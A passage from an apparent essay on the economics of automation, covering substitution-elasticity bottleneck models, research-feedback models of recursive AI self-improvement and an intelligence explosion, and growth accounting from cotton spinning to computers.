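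Now suppose that a share a of the tasks becomes free. When σ is below one, the terms for the free tasks shrink to zero and only the share 1 − a remains. If workers can't move, the amount of each remaining task stays the same, and the first formula gives a ceiling of

(1 − a)^(−σ/(1−σ))

If workers can move, they all crowd into the remaining tasks and do 1/(1 − a) times as much of each as before. Multiplying the two factors gives the higher ceiling:

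(1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ))

The table shows how many times output can rise if nine tenths of all tasks become free.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if workers can't move | Ceiling if workers can move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no gain) | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 37 | 370 |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling |

In every row with a ceiling, letting workers move raises the ceiling tenfold, because ten times as many people now do the last tenth of the work. Amdahl's ceiling of ten comes entirely from this movement. The rest of the gain in the lower rows comes from substitution, as people use relatively less of the scarce tasks and much more of the free ones.

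As people speed up one task after another, easier substitution makes both the early gains and the late jump in output larger than under Amdahl's law. With an elasticity of one half and free movement, the formula gives an overall speedup that is the square of Amdahl's. In the ten-stage example where one stage becomes instant every year, output would rise by 23 percent in the first year rather than 11 percent, and would quadruple in the ninth year rather than double.

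At an elasticity of one or above, making any single task free, however small, would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti take this as a reason to think that the true elasticity is below one. Free paper clips would clearly not make output infinite, so the argument does rule out a high elasticity, but only in the extreme case where a task is free. People may be able to substitute fairly easily at first and then find it harder and harder, which a formula with a constant elasticity can't represent.

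### O-rings, weak links and infinite software

In Kremer's O-ring model, the chances of success at each step multiply, so the reliability of the other steps limits the gain from improving one. If ten workers each succeed 80 percent of the time, making one of them perfect raises the share of sound products from 11 to 13 percent. If the other nine are already perfect, the same improvement raises it from 80 to 100 percent.

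The absolute gain is more than seven times as large in the second case, but the proportional gain is 25 percent in both. This differs from Amdahl's law, where the proportional gain also grows as the other stages improve. Nobody can succeed more than 100 percent of the time, so a firm with nine perfect workers can't make up for an unreliable tenth by improving the others. Kremer concluded that firms with reliable workers in most positions would pay the most for another reliable worker. The best workers would end up working together, and small differences in skill would lead to large differences in pay.

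Jones's weak-link argument applies the same intuition to quantities. In his iPhone example, Apple has to get design, manufacturing, marketing, retail and customer service right, and failing at any of them can destroy much of the value. In slides for a Stanford reunion in May 2026, Jones noted that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. The size of the effect depends on the elasticity. If the links are equally important and workers can't move between them, output would rise to 2.3 times its original level with an elasticity of 0.3, and to 6.7 times with an elasticity of one half. Either increase is small compared with the infinite improvement in the 17 links, but would be enormous for an actual economy.

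Jones's best-known illustration is infinite software. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, and he concluded that with an unlimited amount of it "we'd be just 2% richer". The figure comes from the lower ceiling in the table's formula, with a share of 2 percent and an elasticity of one half. Other assumptions also give small gains. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is only 0.9 percent. If everyone who makes software could move to equally productive work elsewhere, it would be 2.9 percent, or 4.1 percent with an elasticity of one half.

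The example's 2 percent figure is more open to challenge, because it covers only the tasks that the software industry does now. Infinitely good and cheap software would presumably take over work that accountants, lawyers and engineers now do, and the relevant share would then be much larger.

Jones and Tonetti also suppose that machines do all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, with infinite productivity. If this work earns a third of GDP and the elasticity is 0.3, they find that output rises by only 18 percent. This is a first-round effect, because it assumes that the displaced workers and other resources, a third of the economy's total, are left idle. If they could do the remaining work as productively as the people and machines already doing it, the gain would be about 78 percent. That is surely too high, because a former accountant is not automatically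 a good electrician, and twice as many electricians would need more tools and vans.

### Work that growth does not need

In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task that remains slow holds the economy back. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) argues that only some kinds of work do this. He imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power, and he divides that work into bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, and supplementary work, which is not.

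Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, restates the formal definition of a bottleneck as a task for which, whenever output grows without limit, either the amount of the task or the value of one more unit of it must also grow without limit. Supplementary work does not meet this definition. Live theatre might be supplementary if the rest of the economy could keep growing with the same number of plays each year and there were a limit to what audiences would ever pay for one more.

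Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck is broader than Amdahl's. It includes tasks with an elasticity of one, which become more valuable as the rest of the economy grows but put no ceiling on output. In his model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, and growth then depends on how fast computing power expands. People may keep some of the supplementary work because it isn't worth the computing power needed to replace them. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks much of the work people now do for a living could fall into this group. In the model, wages settle at the value of the computing power that could do the same work, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero.

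Tasks that machines can't or won't do are not necessarily bottlenecks. Baumol noticed something similar when he wrote that stately homes had almost vanished. They had become very expensive to run, but this did not stop the economy from growing, because people found other places to live.

### Whether people can get around a bottleneck

Critics of the bottleneck argument often object that people respond to bottlenecks. When a task holds everything else up, its price rises, which gives workers, investors and inventors a reason to turn to it.

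The higher ceiling already accounts for the movement of workers. This movement can raise output a great deal, but output stays finite as long as the elasticity is below one. Baqaee and Farhi expect labour to be harder to reallocate over short periods than over long ones, so the lower ceiling is probably a better guide to the first years after a breakthrough, and the higher one to later decades.

Research on the slow tasks can do more, because the ceiling applies only while those tasks remain slow. Jones agrees that weak links are the source of scarcity and so earn high returns, which gives investors a reason to work on them. But as Clancy told Besiroglu, that incentive has existed for a century without raising the growth rate.

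Inventors can also find a new way to do a slow task. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, later used an ox and plough, and now use satellite-guided tractors. Jones and Tonetti treat these as new procedures for the same task, so their model counts the change as a gain in the productivity of tilling. They do not model new methods as extra tasks because, in an economy of weak links, adding another essential task could easily reduce output.

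Baumol conceded that this had happened even to music, where the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance and increased productivity "spectacularly". A half-hour quintet still takes two and a half hours of the players' combined time, but if 100,000 people hear the broadcast, that is less than a tenth of a second per listener. Whether the players are a bottleneck depends on whether people will accept a broadcast in place of a live performance.

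Baumol was less accurate about retailing. Despite self-service and supermarkets, he thought the nature of the work would prevent it from continuing to improve. Yet by Jones and Tonetti's figures, total factor productivity in US retailing grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1987 to 2017, as fast as in car manufacturing. It is hard to tell from the nature of a task whether its productivity will keep growing slowly. Productivity in services is also difficult to measure, as *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* discusses, so some services may have improved more than the statistics show.

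Defenders of the argument reply that some tasks have no substitute. Jones and Tonetti mention helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. They expect people to do such work for at least several decades. Suppose 5 percent of tasks always needed people and machines did the rest with infinite productivity. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, output could rise 3.6-fold if workers stayed in their current tasks, and up to 72-fold if they could move freely between tasks. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5 percent, so a permanent bottleneck of this kind allows a very large rise in the level of output but not a lasting rise in its growth rate.

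This reply combines the claim that no machine can replace the person doing the task with the claim that more of something else can't make up for a shortage of it. Bara's model shows why both matter. It assumes that some physical tasks are impossible to automate, drawing on Moravec's paradox, that machines find it hard to do things people find easy, such as walking and gripping. But it also sets the elasticity of substitution between physical and cognitive work at one. If each has a weight of one half and the amount of physical work never increases, output still grows half as fast as computing power indefinitely, and people keep half of all income.

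If physical work is very expensive but not impossible to automate, the bottleneck is temporary, though it may last a long time. In Bara's illustration, a physical task takes ten million times as much computing power as a cognitive one, and the supply of computing power grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines can take over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical one after about 92. The inputs are rough guesses, and the model includes only computing power, leaving out the cost of robots and improvements in algorithms.

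Professional sport easily meets the first condition, since people watch it to see other people play. Whether it meets the second is much less clear, because an economy could presumably get richer without playing more matches. Care for people with dementia is a stronger example, because no amount of cheap software makes up for having nobody there at night. The objection therefore applies to many of the tasks that look like bottlenecks today, but the reply may still hold for a small remainder, which is enough to create a ceiling if the elasticity is well below one.

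### How large the elasticity is

Economists have not measured the elasticity between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Gechert and colleagues reviewed many such studies and found a mean of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7, and Young finds 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti regard these numbers as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because the measured substitution also includes firms replacing labour with capital by automating another task.

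Evidence from supply chains points to even lower values. Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies that found elasticities well below one, and sometimes close to zero, between the inputs firms buy and between those inputs and labour. These studies cover business-cycle fluctuations, when firms have little time to redesign anything. Elasticities also depend on how broad the categories are. Baqaee and Farhi note that whole sectors, such as food and medicine, tend to complement each other, while firms within a sector, such as two bakeries, tend to be substitutes.

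Computers offer a test over a much larger range of prices because they have become so much cheaper. If the elasticity is below one, falling prices should reduce the share of income that goes to computers. According to Jones and Tonetti, that share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The fall fits an elasticity below one, but the earlier rise doesn't, since computers were getting cheaper then too. However, firms were also finding new uses for computers, which may have raised the share. The evidence suggests that computing and other inputs complement each other in the long run, but one industry's share isn't enough to estimate the elasticity for the whole economy.

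The remaining uncertainty about the elasticity matters little for a small industry but a great deal for automation on a much larger scale. If software became free and workers could move freely, output would rise by 3 percent with an elasticity of 0.3 and 7 percent with an elasticity of 0.7. If nine tenths of tasks became free and workers could move, the ceiling would be 27 times today's output with the lower elasticity and more than 2,000 times with the higher one. The elasticity estimates all come from economies in which people still do a large share of the work, so applying them to an economy with almost everything automated is a long extrapolation.

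## Models in which faster research speeds up further research

In an economy of weak links, slow tasks limit overall progress only while they stay slow, and how long that lasts depends largely on research. Research also consists of tasks, some of which AI has already made faster. A one-time speedup of research normally advances technology, but growth then gradually returns to its old rate. The gain compounds only if better technology keeps making research faster.

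Whether progress keeps accelerating when machines design their own successors depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last, and on how much more research the improved machine can do. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The ability to design better machines is not enough to guarantee an explosion. If every machine takes twice as long to design its successor as the previous machine took, the sequence of better machines never ends, but progress slows to a crawl.

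### The research equation

Growth economists usually describe the pace of research with an equation of this kind:

growth rate of technology = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort, A is the technology's current level, and δ (delta) is a constant. λ (lambda) lies between zero and one and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is one half, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is one, the same number of researchers produces half the percentage growth once A has doubled.

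Computer chips are the standard evidence that β is above zero. Moore's law is the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Charles Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that sustaining this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to percentage growth therefore fell by about 7 percent a year over roughly four decades.

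The equation also shows how a one-time speedup fades. Suppose λ and β are both one, and research effort and technology each grow by 4 percent a year. Then a new tool doubles what every researcher can do. Growth jumps to 8 percent, but researchers now use up the easier ideas sooner, so growth falls to 5.3 percent after 17 years and keeps falling towards 4. The technology ends up twice as advanced as it would have been without the tool, which is a level effect. Growth would stay at 8 percent only if the tool kept improving by about 4 percent a year.

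### When AI does all of the research

An AI that could do all of AI research might keep improving in this way. In the simplest model, as Epoch AI describes it, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Research effort then grows in step with the technology it produces.

The loop accelerates if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, or the number of times the technology's performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When returns are above one, each doubling of effort yields more than enough progress to supply the next doubling. The table shows how long successive doublings of performance take if the first takes a year and the AI researchers never duplicate each other's work.

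| Returns to research | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 16 years | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.07 | 11.5 months | 10 months | 8 months | 8.2 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Performance would become infinite after about three years and five months with returns of two, but only after more than 22 years with returns of 1.07. In the slower case, an observer would struggle for most of the first decade to tell the acceleration from steady growth. The debate often concentrates only on whether returns exceed one, but how far they exceed it is a separate question.

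If effort and technology have both grown steadily, the returns to research equal technology's growth rate divided by effort's. Over roughly four decades, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little more than four times, so the returns were about five. That is far above the threshold for an explosion, even though ideas got much harder to find. Chip progress didn't explode, because people design chips and denser chips don't automatically supply more designers. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore can't rule out an explosion by itself. It shows only that progress needs growing effort, which AI might supply.

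Delays limit how fast any feedback loop can run. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) puts the time to train a new leading AI model at about three months, though smaller improvements made after the main training take much less time. A doubling every 16 days would have to come almost entirely from those smaller improvements. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the more general point that performance can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero.

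Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. If AI improved twofold in one three-month round, fourfold in the next and eightfold in the one after, its growth rate would keep rising, but its performance would be finite on every date. The difference might not matter much to people living through it, but it matters for interpreting the models, because an infinite result usually means that the equations leave out some delay or physical limit.

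### When AI does only part of the research

AI does not yet do all of AI research, let alone all research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled partial automation by dividing both production and research into tasks that machines gradually take over. According to the summary of their result in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), AI that replaced people in producing ideas could in principle lead to a growth singularity, in which output becomes infinite in finite time, but the sectors that are hard to improve keep growth bounded.

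Partial automation can still support steady compounding. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is one half, machines are abundant, and each year they take over 5 percent of the tasks that people still do. The ceiling formula for workers who can move between tasks then implies that a fixed group of researchers can do about 11 percent more research every year. This has the same effect on technology as hiring 11 percent more researchers a year, so growth continues at a steady rate. Growth speeds up only if machines take over a rising percentage of the remaining tasks.

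Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, studies how much better AI would immediately speed up research. In his model, the speedup depends on the share of research tasks AI does, how well it does them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold research back.

A small improvement in the productivity of research machines raises the pace of research by the percentage improvement times the machines' share of research spending. Hulten's theorem similarly weights gains by a spending share. If a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and they become 1 percent more productive, it does about a third of a percent more research. Labour accounts for around two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones uses one third for machines. That share is probably too high for AI, because it also includes spending on buildings,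 materials, microscopes and particle accelerators.

Large improvements raise the pace of research by less than this rule implies, because the machine share shrinks as machines improve. With an elasticity of one half, machines that are ten times as productive raise the pace by 68 percent, and the machine share falls from 33 to 14 percent. Infinitely productive machines would multiply the pace by 2.25. Infinitely capable AI that can do only half of the machine tasks would multiply it by 1.44.

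Taking over people's tasks has a much larger effect. If infinitely capable machines also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, research could go four times as fast. If they took over 90 percent, it could go 225 times as fast. Jones calls AI "transformative" if it makes progress ten times as fast. With the same assumptions, AI can't reach that threshold until it takes over about half of the human tasks, however good it is. At 60 percent, the machines would have to be roughly 100 times as productive as now, and at 80 percent, about ten times. But wider automation speeds up research only a little if the machines are barely better value than people. If they took over every task without getting any better, research in Jones's main example would go only 2.25 times as fast.

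Jones takes the elasticity of one half from his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The study compared the output of teams whose members differed in ability, so the elasticity measures how well one person can make up for another. Applying it to machines and people is a guess, though a reasonable one. Jones also points out that a computer can take a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

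All of these figures describe the initial rise in the pace of research. In most fields, the speedup then fades, as in the research equation, because a discovery such as a better cancer drug does not help much in finding the next one. AI research is different because its product can also do the research.

### Why the loop needs both capability and efficiency

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the task approach to this special case. Earlier models added up all research effort into a single quantity. This implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. In his model, there are some research tasks that a given AI cannot do, no matter how many copies of it a company runs.

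He defines an AI's capability as the share of research tasks it can do, and its efficiency as its research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. An AI that gets better at a task it can already do counts as more efficient, not more capable. He holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed, so any acceleration must come from software.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough computing power to run AI that does as much work as another 100. Once AI can do half of the tasks, the laboratory does as much research as 200 people. Extending AI to the other half adds nothing, because there is no more computing power to run it and people would still have to do much of the work. If AI instead remains limited to half of the tasks but becomes infinitely efficient, the people all move to the other half, and the laboratory does as much research as about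 590 people, given Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61. Research cannot rise further because it is limited by the tasks that people still do. It can grow without limit only if AI's capability and efficiency both keep improving.

Growth accelerates only if efficiency and the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research both rise fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of ideas. Tadepalli expresses this condition as two returns that must each exceed one. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and capability returns are the same measure for the ceiling. In the long run, the lower return determines the pace of growth.

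He estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of AI efficiency (0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year) by that of staff at leading laboratories (0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year), which gives 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software and the rest to greater computing power, which his model holds fixed. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work, based on how working time divides between short and long tasks in METR's collection. These figures imply that better software raises the human ceiling about twentyfold a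 year. The resulting capability returns are 3.45.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range based on published estimates.

| | Main estimate | Median simulation | 95 percent interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

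Progress accelerates in 49 percent of the simulations. In 37 percent only capability improves fast enough, in 7 percent only efficiency does, and in 7 percent neither does. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because that figure depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. A main estimate of 1.07 is also so close to the threshold that lowering it by less than a tenth would remove the acceleration.

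Most of the uncertainty comes from how quickly AI is becoming more efficient. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth accelerates, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth do. One of Tadepalli's sources, which compares the prices of AI models that reach the same score on graduate-level science questions, implies a 3.2-fold gain a year. Another finds that improvements that work equally well at any scale of training added up to only a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years. Using only the first estimate would give efficiency returns of about 1.4, and using only the second would give about 0.1. Other researchers' estimates also fall on both sides of one, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

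The capability estimate looks safer. Using Tadepalli's lowest figure for how quickly longer horizons automate the remaining work would reduce the returns from 3.45 to about 1.4, as would assuming that research tasks can't substitute for one another at all. Making both changes would reduce the returns below one. The interval also doesn't reflect the limits of the task data. The estimate depends on how common very long tasks are, but only 15 of the tasks that people had timed were longer than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours. Those tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. If the last human tasks in AI research are difficult for reasons other than length, such as choosing what to study, longer horizons could automate them much more slowly than the model assumes.

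Tadepalli's model could also be too cautious. It treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as only more efficient, which leaves out a mechanism that matters a great deal in the AI 2027 forecast. It also can't describe complete automation, because it assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks.

### Whether research needs more computing power

Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the power needed to train new models and run experiments. He says a shortage of computing power for either could prevent an explosion. By his figures, counting experiments as a research input alongside staff raises the estimated growth in research effort from 2.4-fold to about 3.2-fold a year and lowers the estimated efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8.

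How much experiments matter depends on whether more or better researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If firms respond to such a change by greatly increasing computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably substitutes.

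Whitfill and Wu's estimates of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power lead to opposite conclusions. When they treat all research computing as one input, the elasticity is 2.58, so researchers can easily replace computing power. When they instead count the experiments a firm can run on models nearly as large as its latest ones, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

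The two versions of the model imply different explanations for the same history. Computing power became cheaper, but AI models grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Firms still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. If the relevant input is computing power, this looks like substitution toward a cheaper input. If the relevant input is full-size experiments, firms were spending more on something that had become relatively expensive, as buyers do when they have no good replacement for it.

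Neither estimate is convincing. The data cover only 27 combinations of firm and year. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for the ratio of research computing to training computing, one to three at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every firm in every year. As a result, the number of full-size experiments a firm can run never changes in their data, which is a serious weakness in an estimate of how much those experiments matter. The simpler version has better data, but accounting for model size changed its result, which should not have happened if that version were right.

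The choice between them has large consequences. If the elasticity is above one, automated research on a fixed stock of computers could accelerate under the same condition as in the simplest loop. If it is below one, the fixed number of experiments caps research effort, and progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because then human researchers could have set off explosive progress without AI.

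Researchers may be able to get around the cap by running smaller experiments. An experiment a thousandth of the usual size can sometimes predict the full-size result, and a laboratory can run a thousand of these with the resources needed for one full-size experiment. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind would not change the condition for an explosion. An AI that kept getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments could change it, because the effective number of experiments would keep growing.

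Progress in AI research may also depend on training larger models. A newsletter post from Epoch AI discusses experiments that compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computing power to reach the same performance in very small training runs, and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. Extrapolated to runs about three million times larger still, the gain exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from two innovations. Much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones that save more computing power as companies build larger models. A laboratory that automated its research but could not train larger models would lose that source of progress.

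Even the largest run in the experiments was about 100,000 times smaller than that, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The effect may also not apply to improvements in training data, which the post's author suspects account for much of recent progress. He also thinks software is improving about tenfold a year, rather than the threefold assumed in older estimates of the returns to research, which would make an explosion more likely. He now considers an explosion less likely than he did before he studied the evidence, but not impossible.

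### Loops through the rest of the economy

If computing power is the bottleneck, AI could help to produce more of it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which progress in one research field helps the others. For example, better software can speed up chip design, and better chips can then run more AI. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is.

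A simplified example shows how feedback loops combine. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in AI leads to a further 0.7 percent improvement through software research, which leads to another 0.49 percent, and so on. The improvements shrink each round and total about 3.3 percent. If each 1 percent also produces 0.2 percent through better chips and 0.2 percent through larger research budgets, each round is 1.1 times as large as the last, so the improvements keep growing.

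In a simulation based on recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of tasks elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the threshold for fully explosive growth at 13 percent task automation, which they acknowledge may seem surprisingly low. The threshold is low partly because the calculation assumes an elasticity of one between AI and human work. Under that assumption, tasks that only people can do slow growth but never cap it, as in Bara's model.

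With a lower elasticity, each additional AI worker becomes less useful as AI workers become abundant, and the growth that AI causes gradually diminishes. Davidson and colleagues regard this bottleneck as important, but show that AI can offset it by taking over new tasks quickly enough. This is Tadepalli's capability condition applied to the whole economy. It is much harder to meet at that scale, because time horizons measured on software tasks provide little evidence about how soon machines will install wiring or build chip factories.

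The loops would also run at different speeds. Forethought expects AI to transform software research first, then chip design, and chip production last. Getting a new chip design into factories and producing a useful number of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. So even if the combined loops are strong enough to produce explosive growth, a shortage of chips could hold back accelerating software progress long before the slower loops caught up.

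The economic loop could matter even without explosive progress in research. Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of growth models that machines able to do all production work, including making more machines, would raise growth dramatically on their own. Output would compound because each machine could help build more, even if new ideas came no faster. Automating research would accelerate the change but might not cause it alone.

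### How strong the loops are now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and eight other economists use simple models to ask whether better AI speeds up AI research enough for an acceleration to sustain itself. In a note published by METR (2026), he and his co-author Parker Whitfill describe their numerical estimates as a very loose first draft. They consider several reasons an acceleration could fizzle out, including that data, computing power or experiments could run short, and that AI could gain skills that help with AI research but little else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much a more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms.

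Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from better AI to AI research, and others only for AI that develops its successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that AI is already speeding up the company's work but can't yet design its own successor autonomously. Feedback has clearly begun, but this doesn't show that it can sustain an acceleration.

If the loop is too weak today, it could still become strong enough as AI does more of the research, even if the returns to research stay the same. Suppose AI accounts for a third of research spending, the share that Benjamin Jones uses for all research machines. A 1 percent improvement in AI then speeds up research by only a third of a percent, so the returns to research would have to exceed three for progress to accelerate. If AI did nearly all of the research, returns only slightly above one would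 be enough. At Tadepalli's efficiency estimate of 1.07, AI would have to account for more than 93 percent of the research effort, and none of the remaining human tasks, experiments or training runs could become a new bottleneck.

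## What growth accounting shows, from cotton to computers

Nobody has yet seen an economy in which machines do nearly all of the research, but inventors have made single tasks a hundred or a thousand times faster. Economists use a method called growth accounting to measure how much such inventions added to national growth. In most of the cases they have studied, a famous invention added very little at first and contributed most decades later.

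### How the accounts work

Growth accounting, in the form that the economist Robert Solow gave it in 1957, is the calculation that yields total factor productivity growth as a remainder. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) does this for American private business outside farming. In 2025 capital grew by 2.7 percent and labour by 1.1 percent, and with capital weighted at a little over a third, the two together grew by 1.7 percent. Output grew by 2.6 percent, and the Bureau put the remainder at 0.8 percent. (The numbers don't quite add up because of rounding.)

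To divide the remainder among industries, economists weight each industry's productivity growth by its sales as a share of GDP, as in Hulten's theorem. Because these shares change from year to year, the accounts reflect the shift Baumol described towards industries with slow productivity growth.

Growth accounting can miss several things, including improvements in quality. If a new computer costs the same as last year's and is twice as fast, statisticians have to decide how much extra output that speed represents, and measured growth leaves out any improvement they overlook. The economist William Nordhaus showed in the 1990s how large such errors can become. He measured the price of light, from candles to fluorescent bulbs, and found that conventional price indexes had overstated its rise since 1800 by a factor of around a thousand.

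New goods are even harder to account for. In *Total Factor Productivity*, Hulten puts American output per head at $765 just before the Revolution and $26,847 in 1997, both in 1992 dollars, a 35-fold rise. But nobody in 1775 could have bought an antibiotic or a telephone call at any price, so the comparison leaves out much of what changed.

The accounts can also misdate progress. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and five of them spend a year redesigning its warehouses. The firm sells less than it could have, while the hours worked stay the same, so its measured productivity falls even though the new design is a valuable asset. When the design starts to raise sales, measured productivity rises too much, because the earlier work wasn't counted as an investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called this pattern the "productivity J-curve" in 2021.

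Finally, the accounts record where growth appeared, not what would have happened without an invention. If firms buy more machines because a better one is available, the accounts credit part of the gain to capital. The remainder also includes gains from sources other than technology, among which the Bureau lists economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms.

### Yeast and mushrooms

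In *A Vision of the Growth Process* (1998), his presidential address to the American Economic Association, Arnold Harberger asked whether productivity rises more like bread, which yeast expands evenly, or like mushrooms, which pop up overnight in places that are hard to predict. If growth came mainly from something that benefits everyone, such as a better-educated population, most industries should improve at similar rates. Harberger thought it came mainly from thousands of separate ways of cutting costs, which would make the gains uneven and hard to predict.

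His evidence came largely from American manufacturing over successive periods of several years. He ranked industries by their productivity gains and added up their contributions, starting with the largest. In each period, a fairly small fraction of industries accounted for 100 percent of the net gain. Among the remaining industries, gains and losses cancelled out, and the losses had a large effect on the total. The leading industries usually changed from one period to the next.

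The 100 percent figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because losses in some industries cancel out gains in others. Suppose that out of ten industries of equal size, two improve by 6 percent, three improve by 1 percent, three don't change, and two get worse by 1.5 percent. The average gain is 1.2 percent, and the two best industries account for all of it. Without the losses, they would account for 80 percent. Measurement errors also exaggerate the concentration, because industries whose gains are overestimated move to the top of the ranking. These errors would also make the leading industries change from period to period, so the changes Harberger found don't prove that the real gains were so irregular.

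*Yeast or mushrooms?* (Prado, 2013) also found that gains in Swedish manufacturing between 1869 and 1912 were closer to "mushrooms", concentrated in a few industries, than to "yeast", spread evenly. *Of Yeast and Mushrooms* (Inklaar and Timmer, 2007) compared seven rich countries between 1987 and 2003 and found that investment in computing and other equipment was fairly balanced across industries. These findings are compatible because every industry may buy the same general-purpose technology while only a few use it in ways that greatly cut their costs. Concentrated gains therefore don't show that the original invention was useful in only a few places.

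### Cotton and steam

British cotton is the standard example of inventors working on a bottleneck as it moved from one stage of production to another. In the early eighteenth century, it took several spinners to supply one weaver with yarn. John Kay's flying shuttle, patented in 1733, let a weaver send the thread across the loom by pulling a cord. The yarn shortage got worse as the shuttle spread. An 1823 history of the trade describes weavers walking three or four miles in a morning and calling on five or six spinners to collect enough yarn for the rest of the day.

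Three machines then ended the yarn shortage: James Hargreaves's spinning jenny of the 1760s, Richard Arkwright's water frame of 1769 and Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779. The historian Harold Catling estimated that spinning 100 pounds of fine cotton yarn took an Indian hand spinner about 50,000 hours. He put the figure at 2,000 hours for Crompton's mule in 1780 and 300 for mules with water or steam power by about 1795. Spinners now produced more yarn than weavers could handle. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but it worked badly, and for decades manufacturers hired more hand weavers instead, until there were over 200,000 of them. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, but around 100,000 by 1833.

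Raw cotton was another constraint. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 made it much quicker to remove the seeds, and planters in the American South expanded slavery to grow the crop.

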